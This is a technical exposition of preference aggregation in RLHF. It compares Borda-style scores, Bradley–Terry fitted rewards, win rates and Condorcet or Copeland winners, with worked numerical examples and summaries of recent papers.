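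They also assume that the score is smooth in the sense of the kernel, because they could not derive this from the smoothness of the reward. As a check, they sampled 1,000 reward functions for each of several combinations of prompt and response dimensions and compared the norms of the score and the reward. The score had the smaller norm in 89% of samples when prompts and responses were one-dimensional, and in every sample in higher dimensions. With no prompt and a one-dimensional response, it had the smaller norm in only 16% of samples.

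Uniformly random opponents are reasonable when a response is a few numbers, but *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are useless for language models. A uniformly random sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model writes with, is gibberish. Any sensible response beats it, so all sensible responses score close to 1.

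A Bradley–Terry example shows how much information this loses. Two responses with rewards 0 and 1 beat an opponent with reward 0 with probabilities 0.50 and 0.73, and it takes about 34 comparisons per response for the gap between their win rates to be twice its standard error. Against an opponent with reward −10, the probabilities are still in the correct order, at 0.99995 and 0.99998, but the same precision takes about 300,000 comparisons per response.

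Mehta and colleagues therefore allow opponents from any policy, which gives the generalized score B_μ with a separate μ for each prompt. They recommend using the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. This model can be too strong an opponent. If it has perfectly learned to reproduce the preferred response in each recorded pair, no recorded response beats it, and the data contain no wins to learn from. So they test the method on newly generated responses instead of existing preference data. In the later part of training, the method did better than choosing prompts at random, although the results were noisy.

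### Soft-Copeland scores and volumes of policies

Preferential Bayesian optimization reached the same average by another route. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, look for the best point in a bounded region when they can only ask which of two points is better. The Copeland score of a point is the fraction of the region's volume that it beats or ties in a majority vote. They replace it with a "soft-Copeland score", the average of the preference probability itself over the region:

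C(y) = (1/Vol) ∫ P(y ≻ y') dy'.

The soft-Copeland score is B_μ with μ uniform by volume, so despite its name it is a Borda score. It can pick a different winner from the Copeland score. Among A, B and C from the earlier example, A has the highest Copeland score because it wins both of its contests, but B has the highest soft-Copeland score. González and colleagues call the point with the highest soft-Copeland score the "Condorcet winner". This is harmless in their setting because they assume that preferences follow a logistic link, in which case the same point has the highest score under both measures.

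Their estimation method keeps the information that kernel regression on single responses discards. They fit a Gaussian process to pairs of points so that it predicts P(y ≻ y') for any two, then average its predictions over uniformly drawn opponents. The drawback is that the model has to learn a function of two points instead of one.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats whole policies as the alternatives. Several people, each with their own reward function, must agree on one policy for a sequential decision problem. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These descriptions form a polytope (a many-sided solid), and each person's expected reward is linear on it. For each person, the paper computes the fraction of the polytope's volume that gives them no more reward than the policy does, and the policy's Borda count is the sum of these fractions. Dividing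 by the number of people gives an average percentile, as in the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, with μ uniform over the polytope.

But this count can order policies differently from the win rates of their responses. Suppose that there is one situation with three actions, and that each of three people wants a different action. Under a uniform μ over actions, each action scores 1/2 on average across the three people, so every policy has a win rate of 1/2. The volume-based count instead ranks whole policies by each person's expected reward. A policy that always takes the first action is at percentile 1 for one person and 0 for the other two, an average of 1/3. A policy that takes each action a third of the time is at percentile 5/9 for everyone. The two measures differ because averaging rewards and then taking the percentile generally gives a different result from averaging the percentiles.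 The volume-based count can therefore favour a compromise that has the same win rate as every other policy.

The volume-based count is also harder to maximize because, unlike the win rate, it is not linear in the policy. *Policy Aggregation* leaves open the complexity of maximizing it, but does give an approximation. There is always a policy that each person finds at least as good as 1/e (about 37%) of the volume, and any such policy has at least 1/e of the highest possible Borda count.

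## If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry reward, does the score give the same ordering?

If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry reward, the score ranks responses in the same order as the reward, whatever distribution μ the opponents are drawn from. This holds only for single responses, since one policy can have a higher average reward than another but a lower win rate.

### The proof

Under the model, P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), so the score is

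B_μ(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(y'))], where y' is a random draw from μ.

The response y enters this formula only through its reward. We can therefore write B_μ(y) = f(r(y)), where

f(t) = E[σ(t − r(y'))]

is the chance that a response with reward t beats a draw from μ.

If two rewards satisfy s > t, then σ(s − r(y')) > σ(t − r(y')) for every opponent y', because σ is strictly increasing. Averaging over μ preserves this strict inequality, so f(s) > f(t). A response with a higher reward therefore has a higher score, and responses with equal rewards have equal scores.

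The proof needs finite rewards but puts no condition on μ, which can be discrete or continuous, put more weight on good responses or bad ones, or return the same response every time. μ doesn't have to be able to produce y. Halpern and colleagues use the same increasing average in a proof about fitted rewards. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order is the same for every μ under a weaker condition, which all Bradley–Terry preferences meet.

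The majority ordering also follows the reward under a Bradley–Terry model, so the reward, the score and the majority all give one ordering.

### Other link functions

The proof uses only the fact that σ is strictly increasing, so the result holds for any strictly increasing link. It covers the whole ordering, although Mehta and colleagues needed only the best responses.

With the cumulative normal distribution Φ as the link, as in Thurstone's model, the score sometimes has a simple formula. If the rewards of draws from μ are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then

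B_μ(y) = Φ((r(y) − m) / √(1 + s²)).

For m = 0 and s = 1, a response with reward 1 scores 0.760 and one with reward 2 scores 0.921.

If the link has flat stretches, the function f still never decreases, so the score can't put two responses in the wrong order, but it can tie responses with different rewards. Suppose judges declare a tie whenever two rewards differ by 0.1 or less, and otherwise always prefer the response with the higher reward. Suppose also that the opponents' rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Responses with rewards 5 and 10 both beat every opponent, so both score 1, although every judge would prefer the second in a direct comparison.

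The score can also separate two responses that tie in the majority ordering. With the same judges, responses with rewards 0.50 and 0.55 tie head to head. The first beats opponents below 0.40 and ties with those between 0.40 and 0.60, for a score of 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The second scores 0.55 by the same calculation. The scores differ because some opponents are close enough to tie with one response but not the other.

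The single consistent judge from the continuous case is the extreme example, because its link is flat everywhere except at zero. The score is then a percentile, and it separates two responses only if μ can produce rewards between theirs or equal to one of them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this percentile as a training reward and estimates it from a fixed bank of the reference model's responses. Any estimate from a finite bank also has flat stretches. If the bank holds 100 responses with different rewards, a new response that ties with none of them can get only 101 different scores, and every response better than the whole bank gets 1.

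Random errors by the judge don't necessarily change the ordering. If an otherwise consistent judge gives the wrong answer with probability ε < 1/2 in every comparison, a response at percentile q scores ε + (1 − 2ε)q. The order is unchanged, but the scores occupy a narrower range, from 0.25 to 0.75 for ε = 0.25, and the differences between them can become too small to learn from. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents on comparisons with a quarter of the answers flipped. Training collapsed when the flips were independent of how close the comparison was, but hardly suffered when they were concentrated near ties.

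The result also implies that if two choices of μ put the same pair of responses in opposite orders, no reward and link function can generate the preferences. The preferences of the 100 judges who ranked A, B and C are an example, because A scores higher than B if the opponent is always A, but lower if it is always C. This rules out every link for these judges, whereas the earlier log-odds calculation ruled out only the logistic link.

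### A continuous example

Let each response be a real number y with reward r(y) = y, and let μ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The score under the Bradley–Terry model is

B_μ(y) = ∫₀¹ σ(y − u) du = ln(1 + e^y) − ln(1 + e^(y−1)).

The table compares this score with the scores against two other distributions, one that always returns the response 0 and one that always returns the response 5.

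| Response | Opponent uniform on [0, 1] | Opponent always 0 | Opponent always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| **0.5** | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.011 |
| **1** | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.018 |
| **2** | 0.814 | 0.881 | 0.047 |

Every column has the same order, but the values are very different.

The gaps between scores also depend on μ. Raising the reward from 0 to 1 is the same size of improvement as raising it from 1 to 2. Against an opponent with reward 0, the first improvement adds 0.231 to the score and the second adds 0.150. Against an opponent with reward 5, the first adds 0.011 and the second adds 0.029. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which improvement is larger in reward.

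Chen and colleagues give conditions under which better opponents widen the score gaps. In one case, a few good responses compete with a long tail of much worse ones. If the good responses are far enough apart, shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses increases the score gap between any two of them. Opponents from the tail have the same drawback as gibberish, because almost any good response beats them.

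Suppose there are two good responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the others have reward −5. If μ returns a good response 10% of the time, split equally between the two, their scores differ by 0.027. At 50%, the gap is 0.118. A developer who maximizes the score with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 1.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Both cases give the same ranking, but the second policy is much less varied.

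### How much can the score differ?

The slope of the logistic function is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is at most 1/4. So if y has the higher reward,

0 < B_μ(y) − B_μ(y') ≤ (r(y) − r(y'))/4

for every μ. A score gap of 0.1 therefore requires a reward gap of at least 0.4. For the cumulative normal link, the maximum slope is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which takes the place of 1/4.

The bound is accurate for small reward gaps and loose for large ones, since a score gap cannot exceed 1. For a reward gap of d, the largest possible score gap is tanh(d/4), which occurs when every opponent's reward is halfway between the two rewards being compared. This maximum is 0.245 for d = 1, where the bound is 0.25, and 0.762 for d = 4, where the bound is 1.

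As with the constant L earlier, a bound in the other direction requires bounded rewards, because the score compresses differences between large rewards. In the example with a uniform μ, increasing the reward from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.240, but increasing it from 5 to 10 raises the score by only 0.011, from 0.989 to just under 1. Once a response is far ahead of its opponents, each further unit of reward divides its chance of losing by about e, or 2.7, but that chance is already so small that the score barely rises.

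This compression changes the policy that penalized training produces, even though the responses stay in the same order. Zhang and Ranganath point out that, under the Bradley–Terry model, maximizing average reward is the same as maximizing the average log-odds of winning. Those log-odds are differences in reward, so averaging them over opponents gives r(y) minus a constant. Adding a KL penalty to this objective therefore gives the same formula for the best policy, but with the reward in place of the score.

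With responses 0, 1 and 10, a uniform reference policy, opponents uniform on [0, 1] and τ = 0.1, the score-based policy returns 1 about 11 times as often as 0, and 10 about 45 times as often as 1. Changing τ can't make the reward-based policy match this, because if we choose τ so that it also returns 1 about 11 times as often as 0, it returns 10 more than two billion times as often as 1.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, maximizing the average of the preference probability, its logarithm or its log-odds. None of the three objectives consistently gave the highest win rate. How well a training run minimized its own loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did, so optimization difficulties may hide the differences between the ideal policies.

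### From responses to policies

Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model matters only through the policy that a developer trains with it. Policies are harder to order than responses because each one produces a distribution of rewards. A policy's average reward is the average of r(y), while its win rate depends on the average of f(r(y)). Because f is nonlinear, the two measures can order policies differently.

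Suppose that the opponent always has reward 0. A steady policy that always earns 1 wins σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. A risky policy earns 4 or −1 with equal chance, so its average reward is higher, at 1.5. But its win rate is only

(σ(4) + σ(−1))/2 = (0.982 + 0.269)/2 = 62.5%.

Going from 1 to 4 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, and going from 1 to −1 removes 46.

The order of the two policies depends on the opponent. Against an opponent with reward 4, the steady policy wins 4.7% of the time and the risky one 25.3%. The steady policy has the higher win rate only when the opponent's reward is below about 0.8. When the two policies play each other, the risky one wins 53.6% of the time. The order of two single responses, however, is the same against every opponent.

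The reason is the shape of f. Above all the opponents' rewards, f flattens out, so a policy that is ahead gains less from a better response than it loses from one that is worse by the same amount. Below all the opponents' rewards, f gets steeper as the reward rises, so a policy that is behind benefits from more variable rewards. Ranking by win rate therefore favours consistent policies against weak opponents and risky ones against strong opponents, while ranking by average reward does not depend on risk.

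This problem doesn't arise when one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given reward level. That policy then has at least as high an average reward and at least as high a win rate against every μ. The steady and risky policies don't meet this condition, because the steady one is more likely to exceed 0 and the risky one is more likely to exceed 2.

The same problem arises when a single action has uncertain results. In an example from Yu, one action always gets a reward of 0, and another gets 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action has an average reward of −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons if the judge always prefers the better outcome. Under a Bradley–Terry model, it still wins about 66%. If −20 represents serious harm, a developer who looked only at the win rate would choose the wrong action.

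### When the policy is not free to choose

If a policy can choose its response freely on every prompt and a best response exists, average reward and win rate have the same optimal policies, though they can rank other policies differently. The optimal policies return only responses with the highest reward. Zhang and Ranganath prove this for any opponent distribution, and for averages of any strictly increasing function of the preference probability. Their proof assumes that rewards are finite and that the set of policies being compared includes the optimal ones.

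Real models may not satisfy the last assumption, because the same parameters determine the responses to every prompt. Suppose half of users ask for research and half for quick facts, and a developer must choose one answer length for both. Medium answers have a reward of 1 on both kinds of prompt, while long answers have a reward of 4 on research and −1 on quick facts. If the opponent's reward is always 0, medium answers match the earlier steady policy and long answers the risky one. Long answers therefore have the higher average reward, but medium answers have the higher win rate. If the developer could set the length separately for each kind of prompt, using long answers for research and medium ones for quick facts would be best on both measures, with an average reward of 2.5 and a win rate of 85.7%.

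*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two objectives can have different optima even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Its example has three responses with rewards 0, ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 9 (about 2.20). Without restrictions, always returning the best response is optimal for both objectives. But suppose a policy must return the worst response exactly twice as often as the best one.

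The policy with the highest average reward then returns the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best response one-third of the time, for an average of 0.73. Always returning the middle response averages 0.69. Yet the middle response beats the mixture with probability 50/99, or 50.5%, and no policy that satisfies the restriction beats the middle response more than half the time. Always returning the middle response is preference-optimal in this sense.

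Preference-optimal does not mean that the policy has the highest win rate against every fixed opponent, as the win rates in this example show.

| Opponent | Always middle | Mixture of worst and best |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst** | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| **Middle** | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| **Best** | 0.182 | 0.233 |

A developer who maximized either the win rate against the best response or the average reward would choose the mixture. The differences are small, and an exact two-to-one restriction is artificial. But Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect, because it keeps the proportions of the worst and best responses close to those of a reference policy.

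Restrictions of this kind are common when an agent takes many actions in sequence, because it may have to pass through bad states to reach good ones. A robot might have to spend half its time in a state worth −1 to spend the other half in one worth 4. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study agents whose states and actions people compare in pairs. They point out that, even under a Bradley–Terry model, a policy that maximizes preference probability does not necessarily maximize reward.

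Their remedy is to learn the log-odds of each preference and average those instead of the probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the estimates are accurate, the log-odds equal differences in reward, so the optimal policy maximizes average reward. However, log-odds are very sensitive to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. Mistaking a preference probability of 0.99 for 0.999 changes the probability by 0.009 but the log-odds by 2.3, which is more than the reward gap between the best and worst responses in the example from Munos and colleagues.

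## If preferences do not follow the model, does a fitted Bradley–Terry reward still match the score?

A fitted reward can order responses exactly as the score does even when the Bradley–Terry model is badly wrong. This requires that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from μ, that the data are unlimited, that the reward function can take any value on each response, and that some finite reward minimizes the loss. Training on real preference data breaks most of these conditions, sometimes badly enough to reverse the order.

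### The proof

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the reward r that minimizes

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], where y and z are independent draws from μ.

Take a response y with μ(y) > 0 and raise its reward slightly. Against an opponent z, this makes y's wins more probable under the model and its defeats less probable. Write s for the predicted probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). The wins lower the loss at the rate P(y ≻ z)(1 − s), and the defeats raise it at the rate (1 − P(y ≻ z))s, so the net rate is s − P(y ≻ z). Averaging over opponents gives

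∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) (E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] − B_μ(y)).

At a finite minimum r̂ this derivative is zero, so

E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z))] = B_μ(y).

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The model must match each response's average win rate, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

The rest of the proof is the same as for a true reward. The function f(t) = E[σ(t − r̂(z))] is strictly increasing, and B_μ(y) = f(r̂(y)), so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher score. The only fact about the preferences that the proof uses is that P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) sum to 1, so the result holds even when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, X, Y and Z from the earlier cycle have equal scores under a uniform μ, so they get equal fitted rewards.

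In a continuous space, the same condition holds for almost every draw from μ. The theorem doesn't cover responses that μ never produces, because their rewards don't appear in the loss. Comparisons of a response with itself have no effect, since the predicted and actual probabilities are both 1/2.

This proof needs the logistic link, unlike the proof for a true reward. With another link F, each difference between predicted and actual probability is weighted by F′(t)/(F(t)(1 − F(t))), where t is the difference in rewards. This weight is constant only for the logistic function. With the cumulative normal link, it is larger for lopsided comparisons, so the predicted and actual averages may not match.

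### The fitted rewards of A, B and C

For the 100 judges who ranked A, B and C, the conditions for A and B under a uniform μ are

σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) + σ(r̂(A) − r̂(C)) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)) + σ(r̂(B) − r̂(C)) = 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40.

The condition for C then follows. Solving numerically gives r̂(B) − r̂(A) ≈ 0.44 and r̂(A) − r̂(C) ≈ 0.89, so the fitted rewards give the order B, A, C, the same as the Borda count.

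| | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| **B beats A** | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| **A beats C** | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **B beats C** | 0.95 | 0.79 |

All three predictions are off by about 0.16. With three responses, the errors have to be equal in size because each response's errors must cancel. A's predicted probability of winning is too low against B and too high against C. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, although most judges prefer A.

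The fit can't reveal this mistake. Other judges whose actual probabilities were 0.61, 0.71 and 0.79 would produce exactly the same rewards, because each response would have the same total number of wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, present a 1963 argument that only the Bradley–Terry model has this property. Suppose one item beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Reversing all three results leaves each item's number of wins unchanged. If the win totals contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths, both sets of results must be equally likely, and this forces the probabilities into the Bradley–Terry form.

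### Where the theorem comes from

Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and actual averages to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the model had generated the results. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) contains the version closest to the general theorem.

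Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In one public dataset, for example, annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on all of them has no input showing which standard applied. Averaging over the hidden context gives the preference probabilities P(y ≻ y'), so the theorem applies without any further assumption about the judges. Their version of the theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally common in the data.

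*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) allows any sampling distribution and extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO maximizes the same likelihood but trains the policy without a separate reward model. The ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability replaces the reward, and in the limit of unlimited data these ratios have the same order as the scores. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a full proof for a general sampling distribution.

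### Pairs that are not independent

Suppose P(D ≻ E) = 0.6, P(E ≻ F) = 0.6 and P(F ≻ D) = 0.9. A dataset has equal numbers of D–E and E–F comparisons but none between D and F. A Bradley–Terry reward can match both recorded probabilities exactly by placing D about 0.41 above E and E about 0.41 above F.

| | Fitted reward | Uniform score |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| **E** | 0.41 | 0.5 |
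| **F** | 0 | 0.6 |

The two orders are exactly opposite. The fitted model predicts that D beats F 69% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. A developer could not detect this from the loss, because the model fits every recorded comparison perfectly.

Independent draws from μ could not produce this dataset, because if μ can return both D and F, some comparisons will pair them. Each response's predicted wins still match its actual wins against the opponents it met, which is a weaker form of the first-order condition. But D and F met only E, while E met both of them, so no single function f turns every response's reward into its score. The fitted order here is the order of scores against E alone.

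A few D–F comparisons would change the result. If they are a quarter as common as each of the other two pairs, all three rewards are equal. If they are more common than that, the fitted order becomes F, E, D.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all the responses, unlimited data recover the true reward even when some pairs are compared more often than others. That reward ranks the responses in the same order as the score for every μ. However, a response's raw share of wins can still be misleading. For example, a response with reward 2 that meets only an opponent with reward 3 wins 27% of the time, while a response with reward 1 that meets only an opponent with reward 0 wins 73%. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the meaning of a Borda ranking is ambiguous when some pairs are missing.

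Public leaderboards have this problem of uneven pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the theorem for sites where users vote between two AI models' answers, provided every pair of models has the same number of votes, and warns that the result may fail otherwise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that one such site, Chatbot Arena, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They see no obvious way to extend the theorem to pairs that are not independent.

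Preference data for training can break the condition too. If each pair contains one response from an old model and one from a new model, a response that only the new model would write is never compared with another such response. Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree also makes a pair's inclusion depend on the combination of responses. If a developer instead draws several responses independently from μ, asks annotators to rank them, and uses every pair from the ranking, the two responses in each pair are still independent draws from μ.

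### Fitting under one distribution and judging under another

Even with independent pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by their score against the distribution that supplied the training data, so a developer who cares about opponents from another distribution may get the wrong order. For A, B and C, the fitted reward puts B above A under a uniform μ, but A above B if C makes up less than a ninth of the draws. A developer who filters out poor responses like C before collecting comparisons could therefore change whether A or B ranks higher.

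Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, who each follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own.

| | Reward for first type | Reward for second type |
|---|---|---|
| **First response** | 6 | 3 |
| **Second response** | 1 | 9 |
| **Third response** | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses are equally common in the data. When the third response's share rises from 2% to 4%, the first two swap order, however much data there is. Their scores are within 0.001 of each other in both cases, so the example shows how sensitive a near-tie is. Reversals can also be larger. B scores 0.10 above A under a uniform μ, but A scores about 0.03 above B if C makes up 5% of the draws and A and B split the rest equally.

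Shirali and colleagues also analyze a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimate each political group's rewards for the possible answers and calculate scores from those rewards. Under a uniform μ, "not too likely" has the highest score. Moving a fifth of the probability in μ from some answers to others is enough to put a different answer first. The analysis depends on their model for turning survey answers into rewards, since no respondent compared two answers directly.

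In RLHF, the responses in a preference dataset often come from an earlier or different model rather than the policy being trained. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which one response is so common in the data that two rare responses are almost always compared with it. The fitted order of the two rare responses then depends mainly on how often each beats the common one. If the reference policy almost never returns the common response, KL-penalized training has to choose between the two rare responses using an order that depends little on how they compare with each other.

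### Rewards that cannot take every value

A practical reward model computes its rewards from shared parameters, so changing the reward of one response also changes others. Suppose the reward must be proportional to length, and every judge ranks a 1,000-word response first, an 1,100-word response second and a 100-word response last. All three pairs are equally common. Because the reward has only one free number, it must either always favour longer responses or always favour shorter ones.

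The reward fitted by maximum likelihood increases with length, by about 0.36 per hundred words. It places the two long responses well above the short one, which matches two of the three comparisons. But it also places the 1,100-word response above the 1,000-word one, although every judge prefers the 1,000-word response. The uniform scores are 0.83 for 1,000 words, 0.50 for 1,100 and 0.17 for 100, which is consistent with that unanimous preference.

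Other losses share this fault. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues about rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. For every loss in a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, there is some set of responses and judges for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended this result to richer reward functions. Ge's theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Modern reward models learn their features during training, so the linear case is a simplification.

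*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mentions a possible fix by Hollender and Kraiczy, who reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that the fitted reward agrees with unanimous preferences. But this reward also agrees with majority preferences when they are consistent, so its ranking can differ from the score's.

A restriction does less damage if the reward model can't distinguish certain responses but can give each group of indistinguishable responses any reward. Summing the first-order conditions within a group shows that f(r̂) for the group must equal the μ-weighted average score of its members. The fitted reward therefore ranks the groups by average score and loses only the order within each group.

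Dong and colleagues study this kind of restriction in reward models that convert a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate a reward from it. They compare the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that outputs the true probability of every preference, and split the difference into two parts. The first comes from distinctions that the embedding discards, and the second comes from preferences that no reward can reproduce, such as a majority cycle. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but tends to increase the second, because it exposes more inconsistent comparisons.

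In their experiments, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. A more detailed embedding can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the rest of the model can ignore the extra detail, so this result probably comes from limits on the data or the training.

The loss is a poor guide to whether the fitted reward gives the same order as the score. The orders match for A, B and C even though the fitted model is wrong about every pair, but they are reversed for D, E and F even though the model fits all its data perfectly.

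### When the best reward is infinite

If A and B are the only responses and every judge prefers A, a larger gap between the two rewards always improves the fit, so no finite rewards minimize the loss. Hamilton and colleagues quote Ford's condition for avoiding this. However we divide the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Gölz and colleagues use a stricter condition, in which every response wins at least once against every other. Ford's condition can hold when the stricter one fails. For example, if X always beats Y, Y always beats Z and Z always beats X, the best fit is finite and gives all three the same reward.

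A single consistent judge violates Ford's condition, because the best response never loses. With unlimited data from independent draws, the fitted rewards still rank responses by score as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, but the sizes of the rewards become meaningless. Suppose every response in one group always beats every response in another. The gap between the groups' rewards then grows without bound, and every response in the winning group also has a higher score than every response in the losing group. Within a group, comparisons with the other group add the same amount to every score, so the fit still follows the scores.

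Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid infinite rewards by adding a penalty of (λ/2) Σ_y r(y)² to the loss, with λ > 0. The penalized loss always has exactly one minimum, and under their assumption of equally common pairs the theorem still holds. With a non-uniform μ, however, the first-order condition becomes

E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z))] + (λ/μ(y)) r̂(y) = B_μ(y).

Dividing by μ(y) makes the penalty much stronger for rare responses. The table shows an example where the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and λ = 0.01.

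| | True reward | Share of draws | Score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | 2 | 1% | 0.803 | 0.22 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 49.5% | 0.612 | 0.34 |
| **Worst** | 0 | 49.5% | 0.382 | −0.56 |

The best response is so rare that the penalty pulls its reward below that of the middle one. Multiplying each response's penalty by μ(y) fixes this by cancelling the division. The left side becomes f(r̂(y)) + λr̂(y), which is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so the rewards again follow the order of the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a loss with this structure, which weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it. The loss is meant to stop near-duplicates from distorting the rewards, but it also keeps the fitted rewards in the same order as the scores under those weights.

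Stopping training early can have a similar effect. If each response has its own reward, starting at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes that reward in proportion to μ(y)(B_μ(y) − 1/2). In the example, the middle response's reward rises about 18 times as much as the best response's. Under a uniform μ, the factor μ(y) is the same for every response, so this distortion disappears.

### Sparse data

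The theorem needs unlimited data only so that the recorded win rates match the true ones. If a finite dataset has the same number of comparisons for every pair, and the best fit is finite, the fitted order exactly matches the order of the recorded win rates. For this reason, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* states its version in terms of recorded votes. A leaderboard with a few dozen models and many votes per pair could come close to this setting if it balanced its comparisons.

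Language-model training is much further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Halpern and colleagues stress that preference data cover only a sparse set of prompts and responses. If a prompt has a single recorded comparison, an unrestricted reward would rise without limit for the winner and fall without limit for the loser, and the rewards of all other responses would be undetermined. A useful reward model has to generalize from other prompts, which it can do only because its parameters are shared. A developer therefore can't satisfy the theorem by removing the restrictions on the reward, because with sparse data the reward is useful only with those restrictions.

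Many developers replace the judges' individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The theorem then applies to those majority labels rather than to the original preference probabilities.

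## How can a response that wins every head-to-head vote receive a lower score?

A majority vote depends only on whether a preference probability is above or below 1/2, while the score averages the probabilities. A response that beats every rival 55 to 45 therefore scores no more than 0.55. A rival that narrowly loses to it can score higher by winning its other contests by large margins. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on learners that compare several options at once, describes the same pattern.

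### How C decides between A and B

The table shows how A and B, from the example with 100 judges, do against each possible opponent.

| Opponent | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| **B** | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.40 |

The difference between the two scores is the μ-weighted average of the last column:

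B_μ(A) − B_μ(B) = 0.05(μ(A) + μ(B)) − 0.40 μ(C) = 0.05 − 0.45 μ(C).

A therefore scores higher than B only when μ(C) is below 1/9. How μ divides the remaining weight between A and B doesn't matter. A uniform μ gives C a weight of 1/3, which puts B ahead by 0.10.

The same calculation works for any pair. If y beats y' with probability 1/2 + m, their direct contest adds m(μ(y) + μ(y')) to y's lead, and the rest of the difference depends on how the two do against other opponents. When there are many possible responses, any two of them usually have a tiny combined probability under μ, so the direct vote hardly affects their scores. If μ gives each individual response probability zero, the direct vote has no effect.

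A response can then lose even when a very large majority prefers it. In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of the five people rank blue first, but red has more Borda points, a result they call counterintuitive. Suppose instead that 100 judges rank 100 responses. Ninety-eight judges rank y first and y' second, and the other two rank y' first and y last. The 98 judges place y one position above y', which gives y a lead of 98 points. The other two place y' 99 positions above y, which gives y' 198 points over y. So y' finishes 100 points ahead of y.

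Changing the number of points for each place doesn't solve the problem in general. In Condorcet's election with 81 voters, the Condorcet winner has 31 first places and 39 second places, while the Borda winner has 39 first places and 31 second places. The Condorcet winner could get more points only if a second place were worth more than a first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. The same entry reports Peter Fishburn's 1974 theorem that for any number m ≥ 3 of candidates, there is an election in which every such points system places at least m − 2 candidates above the Condorcet winner.

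### Replacing probabilities with majority verdicts

If we replace each probability above 1/2 with 1 and each one below 1/2 with 0, the size of a margin no longer matters. Under a uniform μ, A then averages 0.83, B 0.50 and C 0.17, so the averages follow the majority ordering. These averages are Copeland scores, with ties counted as half. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to majority verdicts ranks responses by Copeland score, and so puts a Condorcet winner first.

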